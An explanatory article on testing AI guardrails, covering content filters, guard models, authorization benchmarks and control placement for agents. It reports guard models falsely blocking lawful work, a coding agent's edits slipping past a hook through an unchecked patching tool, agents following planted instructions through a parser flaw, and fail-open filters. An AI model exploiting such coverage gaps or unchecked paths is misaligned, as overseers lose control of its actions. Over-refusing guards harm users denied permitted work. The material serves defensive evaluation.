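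In one case, the schema required a value to match exactly one of five types, including "integer" and "number". XGrammar permitted 0, which breaks the rule because it is both an integer and a number. In a tool call, such an error could remove a protection. The office might require a deletion call to contain either a date or a record number, but not both, so that no call can identify two different targets. If a decoder permitted both, the checker might judge the call by its date while the database used the record number.

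A standard validator confirmed that all 124 texts were invalid, and a second confirmed 104. The other 20 may reflect different interpretations of some schemas or features that the second validator doesn't support. Because Cao and colleagues chose schemas with difficult rules, 124 out of 298 is not XGrammar's general error rate. The 305 schemas came from a set of 5,754, so XGrammar misreads at least 2% of that set. The true share could be higher, because the search was limited and the researchers didn't audit the other schemas. The audit did not measure how often a model would write one of the forbidden texts.

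Enforcing a rule too strictly can also hurt performance. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once. Earlier decoders that guaranteed valid output from these models required an object's fields to appear in a fixed order, although JSON Schema allows any order. Cao and colleagues present a decoder that allows any order. On a benchmark of tool calls, the model DiffusionGemma scored 81.6% with this decoder, compared with 37.3% under a fixed order. The new decoder still rejects 18.6% of the 5,754 schemas, mostly because they use features it does not support.

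Even a validator's result depends on its settings. A schema can label a field as a date, but many validators make it optional to check that the text is a date. Geng and colleagues turned these checks on, and Cao and colleagues turned them off. With the checks off, a validator would accept "early July" in the office's date field.

*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema. On complex schemas, these modes could produce valid output less often than a plain request for JSON. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that strictness differs between versions of a service, so an update can change what an unchanged schema enforces. A product may use separate programs for free text, constrained output and validation, as *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out, so testing one program does not show how the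 whole chain behaves.

It is therefore sensible to validate a tool call after constrained decoding, using the enforcer's settings, and to treat an unsupported rule as an error. But validation covers only what the schema can express. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that small models produced well-formed output with the wrong content. A call to delete the records of 7 March can comply fully with the office's schema, so the office still needs its rule about 1 June.

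## Content filters and safety classifiers

A schema can require a deletion call to contain a date, but it can't determine whether an email is threatening or whether the agent has permission to send it. Developers use content filters and guard models for those judgements. A content filter sorts text into categories such as hate or violence, usually with a trained classifier, and blocks text above a chosen severity.

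A trained classifier has no parser output to inspect, but developers can compare the text the filter receives with the text the model or user receives. They can also change an input in a controlled way and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Where the filter sits

A filter in front of the main model reads the user's prompt and can stop the request before the model answers, while a filter behind the model reads the reply. Filters can also run alongside the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that sends the prompt to the model and the guard at the same time. If the conversation continues, the guard labels each token of the reply as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the model writes it.

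Agents also exchange text with tools, which a filter on prompts and replies doesn't check. Microsoft lets Foundry customers scan an agent at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are still in preview, and each point needs its own setting.

An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail scans for violence at the High setting, while the agent's guardrail scans input and output at Low and has no setting for tool calls. Foundry then ignores the model's settings and doesn't scan tool calls for violence. Some controls have no effect on agents. For example, a customer can assign an agent a guardrail that checks whether answers are grounded in their source material, but that check won't run.

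Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway component that sends only the input text to Amazon's filter by default.

Even the name of a setting can mislead. In Microsoft's table of settings, Low flags content of low severity and above, and High flags only the most severe content. Low therefore blocks the most, but the table calls it "least restrictive" and calls High "most restrictive". The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* correctly described filtering at all three severities as the strictest configuration. Amazon's scale runs in the other direction. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of HIGH blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful. A team that moved from Amazon to Microsoft and kept the word "high" would go from a strict filter to a lenient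 one. Both filters would work as designed, so the error would be in translating the policy into a rule.

### What the filter reads

A chat model receives the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Microsoft says the input checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in its standard chat interface apply to the latest user message. Suppose a nurse explains her job and later asks about the signs of an overdose. The model has her explanation, but a filter that receives only the last message might treat the question as a sign of self-harm and block it. The language-model gates that Im tested failed in a similar way because their digest left out facts from earlier in the conversation.

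Operators can often choose what the filter reads. Kong has a setting that controls which parts of the conversation go to the filter, and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how to have a guardrail evaluate only specific content in a message. An operator who narrows the selection has to be sure that the selected text makes sense by itself.

Prompts also contain documents, such as a web page or an email the agent has fetched, and Microsoft offers a check for hidden instructions in them. The developer has to mark where each document starts and ends so that the safety system can distinguish it from the user's own words. Microsoft also tells developers to convert the document's special characters into codes so that the system can parse it. In Microsoft's example of this conversion, the original email greets "Josè", with a grave accent, but the converted text stands for "José",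 with an acute one. The mistake is harmless and probably a typing error, but it was in the documentation in October 2024 and still there in June 2026, which shows that a conversion meant to preserve text can alter it for a long time before anyone notices.

Length limits can affect a guard model's verdict as well as its input, because some models write out their reasoning or a label and may reach the limit before they finish. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested a guard called PolicyGuard, whose answers are limited to four tokens. It reached the limit on all 160 test inputs, and 67 of the answers were unusable. The test system blocked the action whenever it had no usable verdict, so anyone counting only blocked actions would have mistaken these failures for the guard's verdicts.

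### Text that arrives before the verdict

Most chat products display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that a filter can read a whole prompt but only the beginning of a streamed reply. The operator can hold the text back until the filter has finished, which delays the reply, or display it immediately, which may expose the user to unsafe content.

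By default, Microsoft and Amazon both hold each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. Both also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends the text to the user immediately and runs the filter in the background. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 words of English. In one of its examples, a user asks for song lyrics, and the verdict that stops the stream covers 991 characters the service had already sent. Microsoft restricted asynchronous mode to approved customers in October 2024 but had opened it to everyone by April 2026.

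In asynchronous mode, enforcement depends partly on the customer's own application. The filter can stop the rest of the reply, but only the application can remove text already on the user's screen, and Microsoft recommends that developers build in this ability. Each message from the filter includes how far it has checked the text, so the application can track what is still unverified. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that its asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information. An operator who relied on masking to hide customers' phone numbers would lose that protection by switching to the faster mode.

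When a filter holds back streamed text to check it, a shorter interval between checks lets text through sooner, but the filter has to run more often and judge the reply from less of it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about eight words, for streamed agent responses. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that guards that judge every token give unstable verdicts and many false positives, and proposes checking whole sentences while the model continues writing. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* instead forecasts whether the rest of the reply is likely to be harmful. It can therefore stop a harmful reply earlier, but a wrong forecast can block a reply that would have been harmless.

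A developer can make a filter that looks for fixed patterns give exactly the same result whether it checks text in pieces or checks everything received so far. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes such a filter in a commercial product. Its policy is a list of pattern pairs, and it blocks a reply once both patterns in a pair have appeared. The filter has to withhold the chunk that completes the pair because it can't take back text it has released.

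The main difficulty is that the end of a chunk can look like the end of a word. Frost's example pairs the whole words "color" and "shape". If the first chunk is "color", the filter finds a match for the first word. If the next chunk begins with "s", the word becomes "colors" and no longer matches. A filter that permanently recorded the first match would later block the wrong text. Frost's filter treats such a match as provisional until the next character arrives, and it tracks partly completed patterns so that it doesn't have to reread the reply.

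Frost proved that this filter makes the same decision at every release point as one that rescans all the text received so far. The product's separate Python and TypeScript versions agreed with each other and with the rescanning filter in all 101,653 test cases for the production policy and all 100,345 for a public substitute. With chunks of 64 characters, the Python version took a median of 30.2 milliseconds to process 16,384 characters, compared with 96.6 for rescanning. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning was faster.

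Even with the proof, the verdict can depend on how the text is divided. Suppose "color" has already appeared. If the next chunk ends in "shape", the filter blocks it, even if the following letter would have made the word "shapes". If "shapes" had arrived in one chunk, the filter would have released it. Frost accepts this because the filter has to decide from the text it has. A provider that changes its chunk size can therefore change some verdicts without changing the policy, and a test on finished replies would not reveal it. Frost also claims only that the filter conforms to the pattern list, not that the list covers the right content.

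### One tool call in several forms

A guard should give the same verdict on two ways of writing the same action if the policy and the circumstances are the same. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether guard models do this.

Developers mostly train and test these guards on JSON tool calls, but coding agents often write their actions as code. The office's agent might call a deletion function with a date in a JSON field, or it might do the same thing by sending a line of Python or a shell command to a general-purpose tool.

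Demirkiran and Ernstberger started from recorded agent steps in a public benchmark. Each step contains the user's request, the session history, the agent's explanation of its next action, the proposed tool call, and a label of safe or unsafe. A program rewrote the tool call as Python and as a shell command, added a definition of the tool that runs the code, and left the rest of the step unchanged. The researchers never ran the tool calls. The program checked each rewritten call by parsing it back and comparing the result with the original tool and arguments. All 6,764 steps that it could rewrite passed this check, so the original labels still applied.

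A guard's verdicts can also vary for trivial reasons, so the study included two placebos. One added a space after the action. The other added the definition of the code-running tool but left the action in JSON. Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the matching placebo from the share that changed under each rewriting. When only the space was added, 3.4% of the verdicts from a guard called TS-Guard and 4.1% of those from Llama 4 Maverick changed on one set of steps, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

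The main results cover eleven configurations, which are ten guards plus a second run of Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request. Five of the guards are specialised models for judging agents, and the others are general-purpose language models with a safety prompt. On steps from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Yu and colleagues also used, the false-positive rates were as follows:

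| Guard | Harmless steps blocked in JSON | Change in Python form (points) | Change in shell form (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
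| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions in the shell form. The two frontier models, Gemini and Claude, hardly changed. Their largest shift in any error rate was 3.4 points, for Gemini's false positives on a second set of steps, taken from the AgentHarm benchmark. On those steps, Nemotron's false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points, while it caught about as many harmful steps as before.

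Most of the errors added by the shell form were false blocks. Each of the five specialised guards judged 352 harmful and 868 harmless AgentDojo steps, and across all five the shell form led to 7 new misses and 1,151 new false blocks. If an office put one of the four affected guards in front of a coding agent, the main problem would be that the guard kept blocking legitimate work.

TS-Guard is the clearest case because it judges single steps and did well on the original calls. It blocked 7.8% of the harmless AgentDojo steps in JSON and 29% in the shell form, including 196 it had allowed in JSON. On the benchmark its developers had built their work around, the rate rose by 37.8 points. The Python form uses a similar wrapper tool but had only a quarter of the effect on AgentDojo, so the way the command was written mattered more than the presence of the wrapper.

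TS-Guard also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the harmful steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that it had become worse at telling harmful steps from harmless ones, not just more cautious, because its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless steps) fell from 0.903 to 0.829. These figures don't prove this, since a guard that had only become more cautious would also block more steps of both kinds and could lose balanced accuracy as a result.

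The other three affected guards provide weaker evidence. They normally judge whole sessions or plans, so the researchers had to adapt them to single steps, and they performed poorly even on the JSON calls. Of the two guards built for single steps, TS-Guard was affected and StepGuard was not. StepGuard's developers trained it on different actions in the same context. This may have taught it to attend to what an action does, but five guards are too few to establish the cause.

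#### Judging the agent's explanation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also removed the agent's explanation and left the tool call in JSON. AgentDoG then blocked 11.9 percentage points more of the harmless AgentDojo steps. Claude blocked 3.2 points fewer, apparently because the explanations had repeated the planted instructions. Removing the explanation also made Gemini miss 4.4 points more of the harmful AgentHarm steps, but only when it did not have the user's request.

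Gemini evidently used the agent's explanation to infer the agent's intent when it had no better source. The tool ignores the explanation when it carries out the call, so two calls that differ only in their explanations have the same *e(x)*. A guard that relies on the explanation can therefore misjudge an action whenever the agent describes it inaccurately.

#### Why a parser fixes these cases

A parser of about forty lines, placed in front of the guard, can turn the Python or shell form back into the original JSON call. The effect then disappears because the guard receives the original input. The JSON call is a canonical form, like the office's year-month-day dates.

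The fix works because a program rewrote each JSON call by fixed rules, in one standard style, so the parser only has to reverse those rules. Code that an agent writes freely may contain variables, loops or several actions on one line, and may not correspond to any single JSON call. A parser for such code would have to predict what the shell does with it, which the command checkers described earlier got wrong. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say their parser is no defence for arbitrary code, although they take it as a small example of judging an action's effect instead of its text.

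### One tool call under different permissions

A guard that blocked everything would pass a test of consistency between forms. AgentDoG nearly did this in the shell form, where it blocked about 93% of harmless AgentDojo steps. A useful guard also has to change its verdict when the same action goes from permitted to forbidden. For example, if a manager authorises the office's agent to delete one record from May and then withdraws the permission, the guard should block the same tool call it would have allowed before.

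Jing and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, to test this. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation, including details like the amount and the recipient, and pairs it separately with four sets of evidence about who authorised it. Two sets make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden, for instance because someone has revoked the permission. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled all 200 cases. They all agreed on 186, and the rest were settled by discussion. When a guard allowed an operation, a local test system carried it out, and separate checks confirmed the effect.

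Eight guard configurations judged the 160 cases in the test set, half of them lawful:

| Configuration | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Lawful operations carried out (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
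| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard as a control because it detects fixed categories of harmful content and does not apply a permissions policy. A refund contains no harmful language whether or not anyone authorised it, so the guard allowed nearly everything. Good results on content safety are therefore no evidence that a guard will enforce permissions.

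#### Lawful requests that a guard refused

The benchmark's second part consists of public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide who may access what. Each system's own engine supplies the correct answers. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which had made no errors on the written scenarios, wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or nearly 23%. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied 10 permitted requests and approved 1 of the 448 forbidden ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests.

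In one of its false blocks, Safeguard denied a user's request to view an expense she had submitted, even though the text it received included the two rules that allowed it. Submitters can edit their expenses, and anyone who can edit an expense can view it. Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval let a user view a whole folder because he owned a document inside it.

Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet repeated false denials may switch the guardrail off or grant broader permissions. Operators can count such false positives before the guardrail affects anyone by using AWS's detect mode, which evaluates content but takes no action. Microsoft has a similar setting that only annotates content, but it doesn't yet work for agents, whose blocked tool calls can interrupt a whole task, as it does for models.

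#### Blocks that were not decisions

Jing and colleagues then compared different ways of asking a model for a verdict. Direct review asked only for the decision. Structured review also asked for the policy's requirements, the model's findings and the supporting evidence in JSON. In three runs with Qwen3.5-9B, structured review produced 117 to 124 unusable answers out of 160. An ordinary count of blocked actions would have recorded nearly all of them as successful refusals or false blocks.

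An earlier run shows how misleading that count can be. Structured review let none of the 80 forbidden operations through, but 58 of those blocks came from malformed answers, and only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead. When Jing and colleagues added constrained decoding without changing the prompt, still no forbidden operations went through, but 71 lawful ones did.

Constrained decoding ensured the correct format in every run but did not prevent wrong judgements. In one of the later runs, which used more random sampling, Qwen3.5-9B still allowed six forbidden operations under constrained decoding. Moving from direct review to the repaired structured version also changed which lawful requests the guard accepted. In five of six comparisons, the guard accepted some requests it had previously refused and refused some it had previously accepted, including in cases where the total accepted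 rose. An office that made this change could see its overall success rate improve while a routine refund stopped working, so it would need to keep a list of requests that must always succeed and test each one.

Adding a second guard has a similar drawback when both must approve. Putting Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but also 171 lawful ones. Putting Qwen3.5-27B behind the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and only 8 lawful ones. The second guard helps if it rejects the first one's wrong approvals without rejecting many lawful requests, which an operator can check only by running both on the same requests.

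The configurations compared here differ in their prompts and reasoning settings, so the results do not isolate the effect of a model's size or training. The researchers drafted the 50 scenarios with AI assistance, and the public access examples may have been in the models' training data. Such exposure could have made those examples easier, which makes Safeguard's 174 false denials more notable.

### Verdicts tied to a clause

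A guard can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It may block a message because the message resembles harmful text from its training, rather than because the rule forbids it. The error appears only when an organisation changes its rules and the guard still blocks messages that the new rules permit.

In the first of two tests in *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took examples that violated a written policy and deleted only the violated rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

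The second test changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised guard, gave consistent verdicts only about two-thirds of the time. Sorting a policy alphabetically could therefore change what such a guard allows.

In response, Li and colleagues built Latent Policy Guardrail, a guard that receives a numbered list of rules with each input. It answers either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the rules it considers violated, in a format that ordinary code can parse. Before it answers, it analyses the user's intent and then the relevant rules. It carries out these steps in ten internal states that never become text, which is faster than writing them out. Li and colleagues trained those states to match the work of a teacher model that wrote out its reasoning. They also varied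 the list of rules between training examples so that the guard could not rely on a rule's position.

On the GuardSet-X benchmark, the new guard reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Its training data included other examples from the same benchmark, which probably accounts for part of that lead. The new guard scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8% on a version of another benchmark, DynaBench, with reordered lists and deleted rules. This comparison is more relevant because it tests the problem the new guard was designed to solve. The new guard took an average of 0.75 seconds per case across the two benchmarks, compared with 8.4 seconds for the small Qwen model when it reasoned step by step and 0.23 seconds for the fastest guard in the comparison.

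These accuracy figures measure only whether the guard's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" was correct, so a correct "unsafe" counts even if the guard names the wrong rule. Even a correct rule number would not prove that the rule caused the verdict, since nobody can read the ten internal states as an explanation. But an administrator can test the cited rule. If the guard blocks a deletion and cites the office's rule about 1 June, the administrator can remove that rule and submit the same call again. If the guard still blocks the call when no other rule applies, its verdict did not depend on the cited rule.

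## Actions that are never checked, or get no verdict

Removing a rule and submitting the call again tests only how a guard treats calls that reach it. A guard can apply every rule correctly and still have no effect on an action that reaches its target by a route the guard doesn't check. It also has no effect if it returns no usable verdict and the enforcer allows the action anyway.

### Edits that bypassed a hook

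In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, published in October 2026, developer Markus Eisele describes edits that were never checked. Eisele wanted a coding agent called Bob Shell to change one part of a web application and its test without changing the application's configuration, so Eisele wrote a hook that rejected any edit outside two source-code folders. The agent made the changes and the test passed, but the list of tool calls showed that neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached the hook to the tool that writes files, but the agent had used a separate patching tool.

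The rule allowed both edits, but a forbidden edit made with the same tool would also have gone through. Eisele's policy covered changes to files, while the hook was configured for a specific tool, so enforcing the policy through the hook required a complete list of the tools that can change a file. Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools and noted that it still did not check shell commands.

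A guardrail's log contains only the actions that reached the guardrail. To find the ones that didn't, someone has to compare the log with a separate record of what the agent did.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) made that comparison systematically with guardscope, a framework that measures which of an agent's actions a control evaluates. They first listed the routes by which a model's decision can take effect, based on how real harnesses behave. Two AI models also proposed lists and criticised the others. The final list had 15 action paths in nine families.

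Some paths are ordinary tool calls, which the harness sends to a remote server or to a program on the same computer. Others involve code inside the harness, separate programs that the harness starts, network connections, tasks for a second agent, or work scheduled for later. When the harness starts a program and waits for it to finish, the check on the tool call covers everything the program does. If the program keeps running after the call returns, its later actions get no check of their own, so Toyoda and colleagues count this as a separate path.

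They then identified eight placements for a control, from no control at all to the operating system's kernel. For each placement, they worked out what should happen on each path. A control checks a path if the action crosses a point where the control can evaluate it. Something outside the policy may also block a path, such as a network rule that refuses all direct connections. Some results depend on the set-up, for example on whether a second agent shares the first agent's harness. In all other cases, the action bypasses the control. Their analysis gives these totals:

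| Placement of the control | Checks | Blocked outside the policy | Depends on set-up | Bypasses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
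| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gateway for tool calls over HTTP, the web's protocol, checks one path because only HTTP traffic passes through it. Harness permissions check five paths because the harness starts the actions on them. The kernel can check 13 because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. The one path it certainly misses is a tool whose effects stay in the harness's own memory.

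Kernel controls cover the most actions but have the least information about each one. A gateway or harness can read a tool's name and arguments, while a kernel control has only details such as a file path or network address, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. In the office that clears out dated records, a kernel control could detect that a program had connected to the database, but not whether the deletion concerned 7 March or 3 July, so it couldn't apply the rule about 1 June.

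### What the test runs confirmed

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each placement. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed credentials. Together, the actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. No language model took part, because the harness replayed the actions in every run.

Before each run, guardscope sent an action that the policy had to deny. It started measuring only after the control had refused that action and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked as if the actions had bypassed it.

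During the run, a separate sensor recorded kernel activity. guardscope treated this record as the ground truth and checked the control's log against it. If the sensor recorded an action for which the control had no decision, the action had bypassed the control. If the control reported a denial, guardscope checked the kernel record for the action, to catch denials that had not stopped it.

The runs matched the analysis for the kinds of action they included. The HTTP gateway, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. Blocking direct network access stopped both direct network actions.

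The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and stopped one by killing a program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel control acts only on the kernel operations its developers have attached it to. ActPlane was not attached to any operation that would catch the tool calls, and it had a documented gap for that kind of network traffic.

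ActPlane's seven out of 15 is a count of actions on four paths with one product. The kernel's 13 out of 15 is a count of paths that a kernel control could check if its developers covered them all, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap shows that a buyer can't infer a product's coverage from its placement.

The findings for the other 11 paths, including every result that depends on set-up, come from analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues repeated the HTTP gateway runs with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts, which is some evidence that placement matters more than the choice of harness. They measured only whether a control had the chance to decide, so a control with full coverage could still apply a bad rule or misread the action.

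### Why another layer may not add coverage

Adding an HTTP gateway to harness permissions leaves the number of checked paths at five, because every tool call passes through the harness's checks before it reaches the gateway. But the gateway reads the request as the harness sent it, and comparing that with the harness's session context could expose a mismatch.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that no combination of controls above the kernel can check five of the 15 paths, because actions on those paths bypass every point where such controls sit.

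According to the results underlying the table, adding both the wider gateway and the network block to harness permissions would reduce the number of certain bypasses from nine to five. One of the nine paths would be stopped, and whether three others were stopped would depend on the set-up. However, the network block is crude because it refuses every direct connection, including those the policy would allow.

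Controls that work at different levels can each cover actions the others miss. In the test runs, harness permissions covered the seven tool calls and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, so the two together should have covered 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a pairing but did not test it.

Most of the existing products in the classification have the narrower placements, and gateways are the largest group. The classification is based mostly on documentation and counts products rather than installations, so it doesn't show how many agents run with these gaps.

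### Confidential emails in Copilot

A gap in coverage can also arise inside a single product. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails as confidential and set a data-loss prevention policy that excludes those emails from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway when they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's notice of 3 February (CW1226324) attributed it to a "code issue", and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Microsoft has acknowledged the error and said it has addressed it, according to John's *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026).

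Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". That is consistent with the bug, since an administrator who reviewed the policy would have found nothing wrong with it. Microsoft also conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

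The emails were in the users' own folders, which limited the harm. Copilot is designed to show people only what they already have permission to view, but the policy was meant to go further and keep labelled emails out of the AI system altogether. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the affected folders presumably contained whole threads, including other people's messages.

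Microsoft's notice does not establish whether Copilot skipped the policy check for these two folders or ran it and ignored the result. Either way, the rule appears to have worked in other folders, so a test with a labelled email in the inbox would have passed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the fix by sending a labelled email about an invented project and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The article points out that Sent Items would have been easy to test before release, because confidential messages routinely end up there.

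*DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that organisations have been able to add their own compliance links since November to the message that appears when the policy blocks Copilot, but this message appears only if the block works.

### An unrecognised command treated as permitted

When an action reaches the checker, the checker must still return a verdict the enforcer can use. Omnigent, an open-source framework for coordinating coding agents, had a flaw at this step. Its policies can limit which repositories and branches an agent may write to and confine the agent to a working folder. They relied on a shared parser to identify the operation in each shell command.

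OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-62676* (2026) explains that the parser did not recognise several ways of writing a command. When a command was written in one of these ways, the parser returned no operation, the policies abstained, and omnigent allowed the command. An agent following planted instructions could therefore write to a repository it had no permission to change, or act outside its folder. The record, published on 21 August 2026, rates the flaw's severity as high (7.1). Version 0.3.0 fixes it.

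Policies sometimes have good reason to abstain. A rule about writing to repositories doesn't apply when an agent lists the files in a folder, and if every abstention led to a refusal, the agent could do very little. But when Omnigent's parser failed to read a command, it returned no operation, and the policies mistakenly treated the command as containing nothing they restricted. A checker needs to return one result when no rule applies and another when it can't read the command, so that the enforcer can allow the action in the first case and refuse it in the second.

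*CVE-2026-62676*, by the security company Kodem, recommends treating an abstention at a security gate as a denial and teaching the parser to recognise more forms of a command. Denying by default protects against forms that nobody has thought of, and the better parser reduces the number of harmless commands refused. OpenCVE classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, so a developer who relied on that label might extend the list and leave the default unchanged.

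If somebody is there to answer, the agent can instead refer an unreadable command to that person, as Joshi's strict checker does.

### When a content filter is down

Content filters usually run as separate services, so they can fail while the model keeps working. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application receives the usual success code and a normal-looking reply, with an error message inside the object that reports the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that error.

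The filter is therefore fail-open by default, but a developer can make the application fail-closed by discarding every reply that carries the error. Leaving this choice to the developer makes some sense, because the developer knows whether the replies go to schoolchildren or researchers. But a developer who missed that part of the documentation gets the fail-open default without having chosen it.

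An application's check for a filtering error can fail because of a one-letter difference in a name. In Microsoft's October 2024 documentation, the object containing the error is named `content_filter_result`, but in the current version it is `content_filter_results`. If an application looks for one name and the service uses the other, the application will miss the error and treat an unfiltered reply as filtered. Checking for evidence that the filter ran would be safer. As of October 2024, several versions of the interface returned a severity rating for each content category, so an application could require those ratings and treat their absence as a missing verdict.

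Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. The documentation says this can occasionally expose unscreened text. However, the request fails if the region lacks the template that contains the customer's screening rules. In blocking mode, permission and quota problems also produce errors.

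Google says it built the integration for high availability during connection failures. Treating configuration errors differently also makes sense, because an outage usually ends by itself, while a wrong setting stays wrong until an error leads someone to correct it. That reasoning doesn't cover a region without Model Armor, where the service may be missing for months and the platform would process every request without screening.

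A Model Armor customer may also find it harder to notice a skipped check. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, warns that a successful reply with no sign of a block does not prove that screening ran. It advises customers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results. Logs help with a later investigation, but the application needs to confirm that the check ran before an agent deletes records. The developer could have the application call Model Armor directly and continue only after receiving a verdict.

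### Choosing between fail-open and fail-closed

The main argument for fail-open is availability. If thousands of applications rely on one filter and all fail closed, a single fault in the filter stops them all, and most of the requests they block would have been harmless. An attacker who can crash the filter can also stop them deliberately. A chat filter is rarely the only protection anyway, since developers usually train the model itself to decline harmful requests.

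The argument for failing closed is strongest when an action is hard to reverse. An office can postpone a deletion until morning, but it may not be able to recover records that an agent deleted overnight. Misses also attract less attention than false blocks, so a fail-open system could run without its checker for weeks before anyone noticed.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let *p* be the share of requests without a verdict that the policy forbids, *M* the cost of a miss, and *B* the cost of a false block. For each such request, fail-open has an expected cost of *pM* and fail-closed has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Fail-closed is therefore the cheaper default when

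*M*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, a miss has to do more than 999 times as much harm as a false block before failing closed is worthwhile. That could easily be true of the office's records, where a false block only causes a short delay. It is less likely for a shop's chatbot if the worst outcome is a rude reply and every refusal may lose a customer.

The value of *p* depends on why there is no verdict. During an ordinary outage, the unchecked requests are much like any others, so *p* is close to the usual share of forbidden requests. But if the input itself causes the failure, an attacker can send only inputs that the checker can't read, and *p* may approach 1. Fail-closed is then the better choice even if a miss is only slightly worse than a false block. This makes omnigent's default much harder to defend than Azure's. A timeout could be either case, since it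 may come from a busy server or an unusually long input.

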